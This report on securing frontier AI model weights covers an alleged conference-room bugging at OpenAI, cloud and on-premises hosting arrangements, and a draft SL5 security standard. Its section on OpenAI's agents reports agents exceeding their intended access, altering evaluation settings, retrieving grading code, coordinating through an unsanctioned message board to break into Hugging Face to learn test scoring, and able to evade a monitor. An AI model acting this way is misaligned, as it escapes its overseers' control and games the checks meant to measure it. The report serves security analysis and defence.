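On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. The company concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty.

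The prosecution's case rests partly on camera footage. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, cameras in the building showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one after finding the recorder. On 5 October it filmed him entering and apparently checking behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that OpenAI's security staff opened an unattended bag elsewhere in the building that day and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. The complaint also alleges that he had used a workplace software tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars.

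Prosecutors later said that his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. They said many of these recordings included discussion of possible trade secrets. If the dates are right, the recording went on for weeks before OpenAI noticed, and much of it took place before anyone hid the device behind the television.

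It is much less clear whether a foreign government was involved. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors alleged contact with the Saudi royal family and said that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and infant son. The engineer's lawyer replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

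On 24 November a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, over the prosecutors' objection. The judge's reason was insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that investigators had found nothing new to support a theory of trade secret theft or work for a foreign state. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming their investigation was over. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

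OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. The controls on weights may not explain this, because a microphone in a conference room bypasses them. A cap on network traffic wouldn't help either, since a recorder can be carried out in a pocket and an hour of compressed speech takes up only a few megabytes. The case belongs with the theft of methods, which is harder to prevent than the theft of weights, according to RAND's companion report. The measures that worked were a physical search, then cameras and a quiet investigation in which OpenAI used its own models to help identify the device and the person who had planted it.

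### OpenAI's agents on its research computers

On 19 July 2026, five of OpenAI's agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private code for grading it. They built on work that other agents had already done. This is OpenAI's account, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI had started the agents itself and given them computers to work on, but they went beyond the access it had intended them to have.

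In a larger incident the same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated that break-in in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The retrieval of grading code on 19 July would fit the same aim, and an agent trying to raise its score has no obvious use for a copy of the weights.

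OpenAI called one such episode a "significant security incident" (Fortune, 2026) and described the Hugging Face break-in as a warning shot. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit is about harm to others, but the same safeguards also protect OpenAI's own systems from agents.

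Those safeguards had gaps at the time. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI was using on 21 July to monitor its internal agents. They reported in October that an agent could have avoided it in several ways. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs and all evaluations of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

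Of the three events, this one came closest to where weights are used, because staff train and test models on research computers. It is also the hardest to interpret. The public account does not establish whether the machines the agents reached could read any weights, or whether requiring a second person's approval would have blocked them. Allowlisting is a weak barrier here, since an agent can do a great deal with approved programming tools. A limit on outbound traffic helps only if the agent cannot change it. These agents changed the settings of a system meant to measure them, so the controls on outbound traffic should run on separate machines that no agent can administer.

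Kok Tin Gan, head of the security firm NyxLab, told Fortune that the task is increasingly to govern what authority an AI has and which of its actions need approval. For 19 July, this would mean looking at what agents can do together. Each of the five agents started from work that others had left, so a reviewer who checked one agent at a time could easily have missed what the sequence was leading to.

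### How more members would change the risks

Adding members would increase the risk from all three routes, but the risk from agents depends least on the number of members. If one operator ran all the agents under one set of rules, the consortium would face roughly the risk OpenAI faced. The risk would grow if each member brought its own agents into the shared environment, because the weakest member's monitoring would limit everyone's protection and members might disagree about whose agent had done what.

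Business software would be a larger problem. Each member has its own suppliers for chat, payroll and sales, and an attacker could get in through any of them. If every member also linked its systems directly to every other member's, five members would need ten links and ten members would need forty-five. The consortium could avoid most of this with separate office systems for the joint project that hold only project data, use few suppliers and have no connection to the members' own networks. Staff would find two systems a nuisance, and some would probably forward documents to the more convenient one.

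Insider theft is the risk that a consortium would increase most and that technology would do least to prevent. Prosecutors could point out that the OpenAI engineer had no legitimate reason to be in that conference room. A consortium's meetings would be full of people from other institutions who had every right to attend, and some of them would have to brief their governments afterwards. A delegate with a good memory could pass on what was said without recording it. The consortium could keep technical discussions small and separate from the meetings at which members make decisions, but members who pay for the work will want to understand it.

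A consortium would also find the investigation harder. OpenAI found the recorder, said nothing publicly and installed a camera, and the arrest came nine days after the discovery. Urenco's treaty required a member state to report a suspected leak to its partners without delay, which seems wise after the Khan case. But in a consortium, one of those partners might have sent the suspect, and a prompt report to every member could have warned him before he returned to the room. A small security team drawn from several members could investigate first, under a fixed deadline for telling the rest. The deadline matters because Dutch officials also had reasons for keeping quiet about Khan, and did so for years.

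## Weights already held by other institutions: Los Alamos and the cloud companies

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published controls mostly cover machines the companies run themselves, but copies of their models are also stored on machines that others run. In 2025 OpenAI delivered the weights of a reasoning model to a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Amazon serves other companies' closed models from its own data centres, and Google installs its Gemini model on servers that customers own. Each arrangement is essentially between one owner and one host, but the owner already has to protect a copy on someone else's premises, as it would in a consortium.

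### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico works on nuclear weapons. The company Triad National Security manages it for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced a plan for OpenAI and Microsoft to put an o-series model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model.

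OpenAI delivered the weights of o3, then one of its newest models, to Los Alamos by hand. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that a company representative brought them in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Model weights are easy to carry because modern drives hold so much. Each of the large drives that Google Cloud requires in a server for Gemini holds 15.36 terabytes, enough for seven copies of a two-terabyte model.

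It is not public whether OpenAI encrypted the drives, how many copies travelled or who employed the guards. Encryption matters most because a thief who took a briefcase could not have used the contents if the drives were encrypted and the key travelled separately. Without encryption, the locks and the guards were the only protection.

Venado now runs on a classified network with no connection to the wider internet, so an outsider would have to get into that network to steal the weights. The location of the weights during their first three months is less clear. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 after moving to the classified network "earlier this year", which suggests that Venado moved before it ran o3. The move was already under way in mid-May, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science*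 (2025). But Vox reports that scientists used the new system for a wide range of research until Venado moved in August. If that is right, the weights may have been on a less protected network over the summer.

Permission to use the model does not include permission to read its weights. Scientists at the three laboratories type questions on their desktop computers, and only the questions and answers need to leave Venado. The machine's administrators could probably read the weights unless Los Alamos uses confidential computing. It is not public whether it does, or how many administrators there are. Microsoft's role is also unclear. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) described it as a partner in the deployment, but Los Alamos did not mention the company in its August announcement.

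OpenAI attached conditions to how the laboratories use the model. For work on nuclear security, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say who makes the final decision. Since the move to the classified network, OpenAI has presumably had no way to see what scientists ask the model unless the laboratory shows OpenAI's cleared staff. A company may accept this from its own government, but a consortium member would be much less willing to accept it from a partner's weapons laboratory.

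By late 2026, o3 is several generations old. A machine without an internet connection cannot download a replacement, so someone presumably has to bring each new model in person. Follow-on agreements will govern later projects, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), so a new delivery may need its own approval. Los Alamos also planned to open two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, in the summer of 2026. If they run OpenAI's models too, there are more copies of the weights to track.

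The public statements do not cover deletion. Governments rarely let storage drives leave a classified system, so OpenAI probably cannot take its drives back. It would have to accept the laboratory's word that the weights are gone, or send a cleared employee to watch the drives being destroyed.

### Models served from Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, sells access to other developers' models through a service called Bedrock. Google and Microsoft run similar services. Bedrock keeps a separate account for each developer in each region (a group of data centres in one area). According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. After a developer delivers a model, Bedrock copies the developer's "inference and training software" in full to the account, which the developer cannot access. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock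 (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff cannot reach the machines that serve Claude through Bedrock.

The host therefore receives some software along with the weights. AWS may need the training code only to let customers adapt a model to their own data, but that code could still reveal some of the developer's methods.

Bedrock also spreads the weights across many countries. Anthropic lists 27 regions where customers can use Claude, including Cape Town, São Paulo and the United Arab Emirates. Some of these probably just forward requests elsewhere, but customers can confine their requests to a single region in Japan, Australia, Sweden or Ireland, so those countries must have working copies of at least some Claude models. AWS also serves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from two regions in India without sending requests abroad, according to its *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI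 GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*.

AWS has built a newer system called Mantle to run models on Bedrock. No AWS employee can log in to its machines, which lack the usual tools for opening a remote session. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that the system accepts only software updates with a verified signature. The parts that handle weights also use remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement that lets someone elsewhere verify which hardware and software are running. AWS presents Mantle mainly as a way to keep customers' data private, but in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, its security chief, Amy Herzog, also credits it with protecting model weights.

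These measures restrain AWS's employees much better than they restrain AWS itself. The company writes the software, presumably approves the signatures, and designs the security system that produces the signed statements. Its management, perhaps under a government order, could approve a program that copies the weights out. Attestation would protect Anthropic against this only if Anthropic, or someone it trusts, checked the statements and could withhold something AWS needed. Whether Anthropic can do either is not public.

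Mantle may not cover the most valuable models either. Anthropic says Bedrock serves the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, only through an older entry point, not Mantle's. It may have similar protections, but AWS's description of Mantle is not evidence that it does.

The commercial terms give Anthropic back a little control. Customers need its approval for more than 500,000 output tokens a minute. According to terms TomAnthony quoted on a technology forum in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, customers using the newest class of Claude models must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse. This data leaves AWS's security boundary. Anthropic can learn from it how customers use the model, but not whether AWS has made another copy of the model.

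### Gemini on the customer's own server

Google goes further and places closed models in buildings that neither it nor another large cloud company controls. In 2025 TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first closed frontier model that customers could run on their own premises. The option became generally available that August, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reported that early customers included three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI. Foreign government agencies therefore already host an American company's closed weights.

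One version keeps the server connected to the internet. Google Cloud and its *Installation requirements* set out the process:

1. The customer buys a server with an exact configuration, including eight Nvidia GPUs, and runs Google's validation program on it.
2. The customer sends Google the results, the server's service tag, the identifiers of its data drives and the keys to an account with Intel's attestation service.
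3. A Google technician visits and installs the software.
4. The model runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off section of the server that uses confidential computing.
5. The server stays in contact with Google to prove that its hardware and software are still the approved ones. If contact fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machine shuts down until contact resumes.

The fifth step presumably lets Google withdraw a model remotely by refusing the check. It also makes the model less reliable for the customer, since a half-hour network fault stops the model too. A consortium member that used the model in its hospitals or army might refuse to give a partner the power to shut it off.

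Encryption is the main protection here, because the connection is fast enough for a thief to copy the weights out quickly. Google requires an upload speed of at least 100 megabits per second, and at that speed a two-terabyte file would upload in less than two days. Google also limits what a thief could gain. Its documentation for this version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter and older member of the Gemini family, although Google Cloud announced a preview of newer Flash models for connected customers in April 2026.

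Customers who allow no outside connection need a different arrangement, because an isolated server cannot report to Google. The air-gapped version works without any connection to outside networks, including Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* states that Google, a trusted partner or both can operate it, and that the customer can set citizenship and clearance requirements for the operators. This arrangement protects the customer's secrets, but it may also mean that none of the owner's staff ever see the machine.

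Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced its own version of the service in April 2026. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the protections in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protected area, the server shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version of the model, the server connects briefly to Google over a private link. Customers who cannot allow even that connection receive a replacement server, and Cirrascale wipes the old one.

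Driggers sells the product, and part of his account is puzzling. If the only copy of the weights disappears with the power, an isolated server has to get them from somewhere after every power cut. Perhaps an encrypted copy stays on the drives and only the readable copy disappears. Google's specification for the connected version is consistent with this, since it reserves six large drives for the confidential virtual machines. If an encrypted copy does remain, the safety of the weights depends on who can supply the key, which is not public.

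Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out a stricter division of roles for running closed models on other people's machines. The platform's operator looks after the hardware, networks and monitoring but must never see readable weights, the model's keys or decrypted memory. The supplier of the confidential computing software must not hold the keys either, unless it openly runs a trusted service for releasing them. A proposal called the Weight Custody Manifest develops this idea.

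### Owner, host and key holder

| | o3 at Los Alamos | Claude on Amazon Bedrock, through Mantle | Gemini on a connected customer server | Gemini on an air-gapped Cirrascale server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owns the weights** | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Google |
| **Who hosts them** | The laboratory, which Triad manages for the US government | AWS | The customer | The customer or Cirrascale |
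| **Who holds the keys** | Not public | Not public, but decryption must happen in accounts that AWS runs | Not public, but the model runs only while Google's checks succeed | Not public |
| **Who can log in** | Scientists at three laboratories can use the model; the list of administrators is not public | No AWS operator and no Anthropic staff, according to the two companies | The customer manages access to the model and Google manages the software; the server's owner should be unable to read the weights | The customer's users can use the model; administrators' rights are not public |
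| **What the contract or terms add** | Review of uses and advice from cleared OpenAI staff | Anthropic's approval of very heavy use, and 30 days of data for the newest class of models | Certified hardware, registered drives and installation by Google | Return of the server after tampering, and a swap or private link for updates |

The row on keys has the least information, though it matters most for a consortium. A host that has both the machines and the keys can copy the weights even if its contract forbids it. The connected Gemini server has the clearest separation of control, because the customer has the machine and Google decides whether the model keeps running.

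These hosts, like the countries that host Urenco's sealed centrifuges, have less reason to steal than a consortium member might. If AWS stole weights, it would lose the developers whose models it sells, and a bank that rents Gemini has little use for the raw weights. So the lack of reported theft by hosts is weak evidence that the same safeguards would work between members.

### Rules for moving a copy

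Google has the clearest procedure for approving a transfer. Besides any required export licence, each connected server needs an order, a hardware check and a technician's visit, so Google can approve each machine separately. OpenAI approved the Los Alamos delivery through a broader agreement whose full terms do not seem to be public. On Bedrock, the developer hands over a model and AWS copies it into its own accounts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts may require their approval for each new region, but any such terms are not public. A consortium would want its contract to require such approval, because otherwise the host decides how many copies exist.

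Google's list of service tags and drive identifiers is close to a register of copies. Customers pay for a licence for each server, according to Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control*, so Google also has a commercial reason to keep the list accurate. Inspectors could use a register to notice a missing drive, but not to find a copy made in secret. AWS could build a register from its accounts, although the number of working copies behind each account is not public. At Los Alamos, which keeps a large archive on magnetic tape, inspectors could easily overlook backups. It is unclear whether any of the storage that holds the weights is copied to that archive.

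Deletion is much harder to verify, because a host can prove that it wiped a drive but not that it never copied the drive beforehand. Google's list of required parts includes a Dell service called "Keep Your Hard Drive", under which customers normally keep failed drives instead of returning them. This protects any secrets of their own that the drives may contain, but it also leaves the host with hardware that once held weights. Encryption helps more than any certificate of deletion. If the weights and the key never left the protected area in readable form, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies that nobody recorded.

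Auditing the host is the weakest of the four rules. On Bedrock, developers cannot see the service's logs. On-premises Gemini keeps audit logs, but SiliconANGLE describes them as a feature for customers, the people Google would want to audit. OpenAI's inspection rights at Los Alamos are not public, and a weapons laboratory is unlikely to open a classified machine to a company's auditors. Google partly makes up for weak auditing with attestation, which repeatedly checks the software and chips in one server. Attestation cannot check who enters the room or what equipment they bring, so a consortium would still need inspectors the host has agreed to let in.

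## A draft standard for the highest security level

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each worked out their own protections with the hosts of their models. A consortium with sites in several countries would do better with one standard that every site must meet. The most demanding candidate is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out how to build and staff a site that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. The Task Force published this first draft, version 0.1, in March and updated it on 4 June. The standard is still only a design, but according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Lisa Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

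### Its authors and its attacker

The Task Force, a project of the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, began in March 2025. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical group of about 100 people from frontier AI companies, government security and data-centre operators, advised by a second group of industry security leaders. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes this as an option for "U.S. AI Labs", and nearly all the rules the draft builds on are American.

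The assumed attacker is OC5, the strongest class on RAND's scale, with up to $1 billion to spend. Such an attacker can recruit staff, tamper with chips at the factory and pick up the faint radio signals that electronics give off.

The draft's 43 controls cover only what takes years to arrange, mainly buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. A developer that starts on these in an emergency will be too late. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice about training methods. They say a developer that might someday need the top levels of protection should already be planning its facilities, staff vetting and supply-chain checks.

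The draft is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each control is a general instruction, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. One requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test its defences at an interval it chooses. The Task Force adds that prevention must include a physical limit on outbound data. Companies that already follow the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would change.

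NIST is writing AI additions to the same catalogue, but for ordinary organisations. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes the reader has already implemented the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls. The finished SL5 standard would instead start from Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data.

### A closed network with enclaves inside it

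Everything happens on a network with no outside connection. The network can link several data centres and even offices in San Francisco. This matters for recruitment, because Thiergart expects that hardly any frontier engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

Any room with access to this network has to be a "Red Zone", built to the standards US intelligence agencies use for their secure rooms. It has soundproofing, radio shielding, interlocking doors that admit one authorised person at a time, and normally no windows. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Shielding would block a bug's transmissions, but guards at the door would have to catch a recorder that only stores sound, like the one OpenAI found.

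Data from outside first goes into a physically separate staging area. Software screens it for hidden attacks, such as training examples that plant a secret behaviour in the model, and people review whatever the software flags. The Task Force admits that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks from a sophisticated adversary.

The weights are kept in weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of the network. Each enclave is in a single building and holds only the systems that need direct access to the weights. Training, inference and research on the model's internal workings all happen there. A researcher elsewhere on the network can send the model a question and get an answer, but cannot open the weight files.

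Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature can run in an enclave. Researchers can't type commands into a live session there, although much research today is done that way. If an AI model writes its own experiments, the code runs outside the enclave on machines with limited privileges. In OpenAI's July incident, agents ran commands on research computers. Under the draft, agents could still do that, but those computers would have no direct access to the weights.

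### The cap on outbound data

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. The Task Force treats this as the last line of defence, because it works even if an intruder controls the software and nobody notices the theft. The limit depends on the weights being much larger than the answers that people need to take out of the enclave.

The draft gives no figure for the cap. If, for example, copying a two-terabyte model had to take at least a year, the enclave could send out at most about half a megabit per second. At four bytes per token and without compression, that is roughly 16,000 tokens per second, shared among everyone who uses the enclave. An AI agent that produces 50 tokens per second would use about a three-hundredth of this limit. At that rate, the 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident would have needed nearly four times the limit.

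The Task Force suggests several ways to save bandwidth. The enclave can delete the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the final answer, or combine many results into a summary. The protected model can also write a short plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave turn into code. Each of these makes it harder for staff outside to see how the model reached its conclusions, which is a problem if they are also supposed to check its behaviour.

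A cap does little to protect training methods or other small secrets. An encryption key is usually 32 bytes long, so it could be sent out in an instant. This is one reason the draft so strongly emphasizes who can use the keys.

### Links, rooms and people

Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. An eavesdropper has to defeat both, so a flaw or back door in one product is not enough to expose the traffic. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a similar "Rule of Two".

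The draft is less clear about the cables. One clause requires all enclave traffic leaving a Red Zone, even encrypted traffic, to travel in hardened, alarmed conduit. Nobody could guard a cable across an ocean this way. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* mentions the conduit only for "nearby connections", so longer links are probably meant to rely on encryption alone, but the clause has no such exception.

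Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights or their keys also require dual authorisation, and one of the two approvers must be a weight custodian, the most closely vetted kind of employee. Software can enforce dual authorisation by giving each approver only part of what the operation needs.

Vetting has five tiers, called Sensitivity Levels or SenLs. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances.

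| Tier | Further checks | Obligations added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and audits of computer accounts | Confidentiality and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel; acknowledging the dual-authorisation rules |
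| SenL-5 | Interviews, and intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for weight custodians; limits on later employment |

Employers repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Employers must also review the tier of every post once a year and whenever its duties change significantly. A similar rule might have caught Khan's change of duties at Urenco's subcontractor.

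### What the chips would have to do

In an ordinary server, the main processor can read much of what the AI chips hold in memory, so an intruder who controls the server can probably copy the weights. The Task Force wants each AI chip to protect its own memory. Weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would block the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. It would then encrypt any output before restoring access. Data passing between chips would also stay encrypted.

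Each chip would carry a secret identity key from the factory and use it for remote attestation. The chip would also have to detect physical tampering, and it might respond by erasing its secrets.

Current chips don't do all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks. Commercial chipmakers also exclude physical attacks, a dishonest host's main advantage, from their security claims.

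Another gap is that an intruder who controls the order of permitted operations could chain them to extract the weights. For example, one operation might copy a block of numbers and another might prepare results for output, though either could be harmless alone. The Task Force sees two promising remedies. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, has the chip's firmware check that tasks run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, a developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none leaks data. This needs no help from the chipmaker but may make the software harder to write.

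The hardware route is slow because chipmakers have to include these features before finalising a design. Customers therefore need to negotiate years ahead, and should test a sample of the finished chips before accepting delivery.

The racks also need enough shielding to cut the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion, partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its own electrical activity. This risk is speculative, but shielding is much cheaper to add before the racks are full.

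### Moving one copy between two members

Suppose two members, A and B, each have an enclave in their own country, and A has trained a model that B is entitled to run. The enclaves may not be directly networked together. Anything too large for A's outbound cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, under a clause of the SL5 Task Force draft on isolating system components. The transfer would go roughly like this:

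1. Two people at A's site approve the copy, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian.
2. Signed software inside A's enclave encrypts the weights and writes them to a drive.
3. Staff take the drive out of the Red Zone, and a courier carries it to B's country.
4. B's chips use remote attestation to prove to A that they are genuine and run approved firmware.
5. Two people at A's site approve the release of the key, which can travel over the ordinary encrypted link because it is so small.
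6. B's chips decrypt the weights in their protected memory and begin to run the model.

The draft does not lay down this procedure. Its rules on approval, media and attestation are in separate clauses, and they would also allow A to hand over the key along with the drive. Waiting until step 4 to hand over the key is much safer, because thieves or customs officers who take the drive on the way get a file they cannot read.

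The draft calls only for "appropriate physical safeguards" while the drive is in transit. NIST's catalogue has a family of controls for transporting, tracking and wiping storage media, but the draft's 43 controls include none of them. The finished standard would presumably inherit them from its Defense Department baseline. Those controls are for a government moving its own secrets, so they would do little to settle who guards the drive after it crosses a border, or whether B has to destroy it or send it back.

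Once B's chips hold the decrypted weights, A depends on B's controls. Two of B's own custodians could approve another copy, and the draft would not require anyone to tell A.

### Training across borders

Moving a finished model once by courier is inconvenient, but using couriers to train a model across several sites would be far harder. The sites have to combine their updates during training. In the simplest method, they do this after every step and exchange one number for each weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model. Under the half-megabit cap, one two-terabyte exchange would take a year.

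A courier who delivers a two-terabyte drive every day moves data as fast as a 185-megabit-per-second connection, but the delay between deliveries is the main difficulty. If a training step takes 20 seconds, each site would complete more than 4,000 steps between deliveries, and by then the sites' versions of the model might have drifted too far apart to combine well.

The Task Force concedes that such training may be infeasible under its rules. Its one suggestion, which it calls speculative, is reinforcement learning with a daily exchange on physical media. This is more plausible than ordinary training because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, and a site can generate and score attempts for a day without updates from the others. But five sites that exchanged updates daily through one of them would need eight deliveries a day, or nearly 3,000 a year. The deliveries from the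 central site would carry either the new weights or the changes needed to produce them.

A consortium that adopted the draft would therefore have a strong reason to train in one building. The cap limits only what leaves the enclave, so the other members could still send in large amounts of data, subject to screening, and receive answers over the network. But one member's territory would then hold the only training site, and the others would have to trust that member not to seize it.

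The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks whether any long-distance connection can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If one can, the task force might relax the rule that keeps enclaves apart. That would make joint training much easier, but it would also give an intruder in one member's enclave a fast route into the others.

### Internal use only

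The draft covers developing a model and using it inside the organisation. The public cannot reach any part of the network it describes, so a chatbot or a paid service would have to run elsewhere. The unsolved problems Thiergart listed in her 2025 talk included whether a developer at SL5 could keep running its model for users at all.

This limits what the standard can do for a consortium whose members want the model in their hospitals and ministries. If the same weights also run on a commercial cloud, a thief will target the cloud, and the shielded rooms will add almost no protection. SL5 is most useful for a model that nobody has released yet, or that the members never intend to release. For wider use, they could put a smaller or older model on less protected servers and accept a higher risk of theft.

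### Whether an employer can vet its own staff

The Task Force doubts that private vetting is good enough, even for internal use. A company cannot search intelligence files, and public records may show nothing suspicious about a spy whom a capable state has prepared for years.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* clause, rewritten in June, now offers two paths. The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to trust. This gives the strongest assurance but may require new legal powers. The second is the five-tier system, which a company can run alone, though it would benefit greatly from government information.

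Employment law makes it harder for companies to vet candidates themselves. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, an employer that buys an investigative report on a job candidate must disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. If the government did the vetting, it could withhold the sensitive details and send the company only a recommendation.

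The US government has started to offer such help. A June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed personnel vetting as one possible form of assistance, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The Institute for Progress' *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author Sella Nevo, goes further and proposes a national programme for secure hardware, software, staff and facilities.

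Government vetting would work better for an American company than for a consortium. French or Japanese scientists might reasonably object to the US government keeping files on their private lives, and their governments might object more strongly. The Task Force lists equivalent screening for non-US citizens and foreign offices as an open question. The Urenco treaty at least had a table matching the members' classification levels, although the table did not make their vetting equally careful.

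### Several members, several security chiefs

The draft assumes that one organisation employs the staff, runs the sites and has no motive to steal from itself. Several of its clauses don't work for a consortium whose members may want to steal from each other.

| Clause in the draft | What a single member could do | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's security chief or site manager certifies each site | Certify its own site and overlook faults | Inspectors from other members certify it |
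| Two people approve operations on the weights | Supply both approvers | Approvers must come from different members |
| Only signed code runs in an enclave | Sign a program that copies the weights | Several members must sign |
| Hardware caps outbound data | Raise the limit or bypass the device on its own premises | Another member supplies, seals and inspects the device |
| Staff report foreign contacts | Treat contact with its own intelligence service as domestic | Members agree on which contacts count |

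Certification is the weakest of these clauses even for a single company. The SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* takes its building rules from US intelligence agencies but replaces the government official who would approve the building with the company's own security chief or site manager. It also questions whether this gives meaningful assurance. Urenco's members had the same problem when they inspected themselves after the Khan affair. A consortium would need inspectors from outside the host country, with the right to close an enclave that fails inspection.

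Changing who approves an operation is easier, because software that requires two approvals can also require that they come from different members. Staffing the room is harder. Keeping one person there around the clock takes four or five employees on ordinary shifts, so the pair required by the draft takes about nine. If each of five members insisted on having its own person present, the room would need 21 employees. Some of RAND's experts thought that at most the "low tens" of people should have access at all, and 21 is close to that limit.

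The rule on foreign contacts has no fully satisfactory fix. Just Security favours the approach in US arms-export rules, which look at a person's conduct and contacts more than at nationality. Warning signs include regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their agents. A scientist seconded to the project by a member government would show both signs if that government counted as a foreign risk, but if it didn't, the vetting would ignore one of the most likely thieves. A consortium's best option may be to accept that such people have divided loyalties and never let two from the same member act together without anyone else involved.

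The rule on encryption devices works better with several members. If one device comes from a supplier in A's country and the other from a supplier in B's, neither government can read the traffic through a back door in its own supplier's device. Crypto AG's customers lacked this protection because they relied on a single maker.

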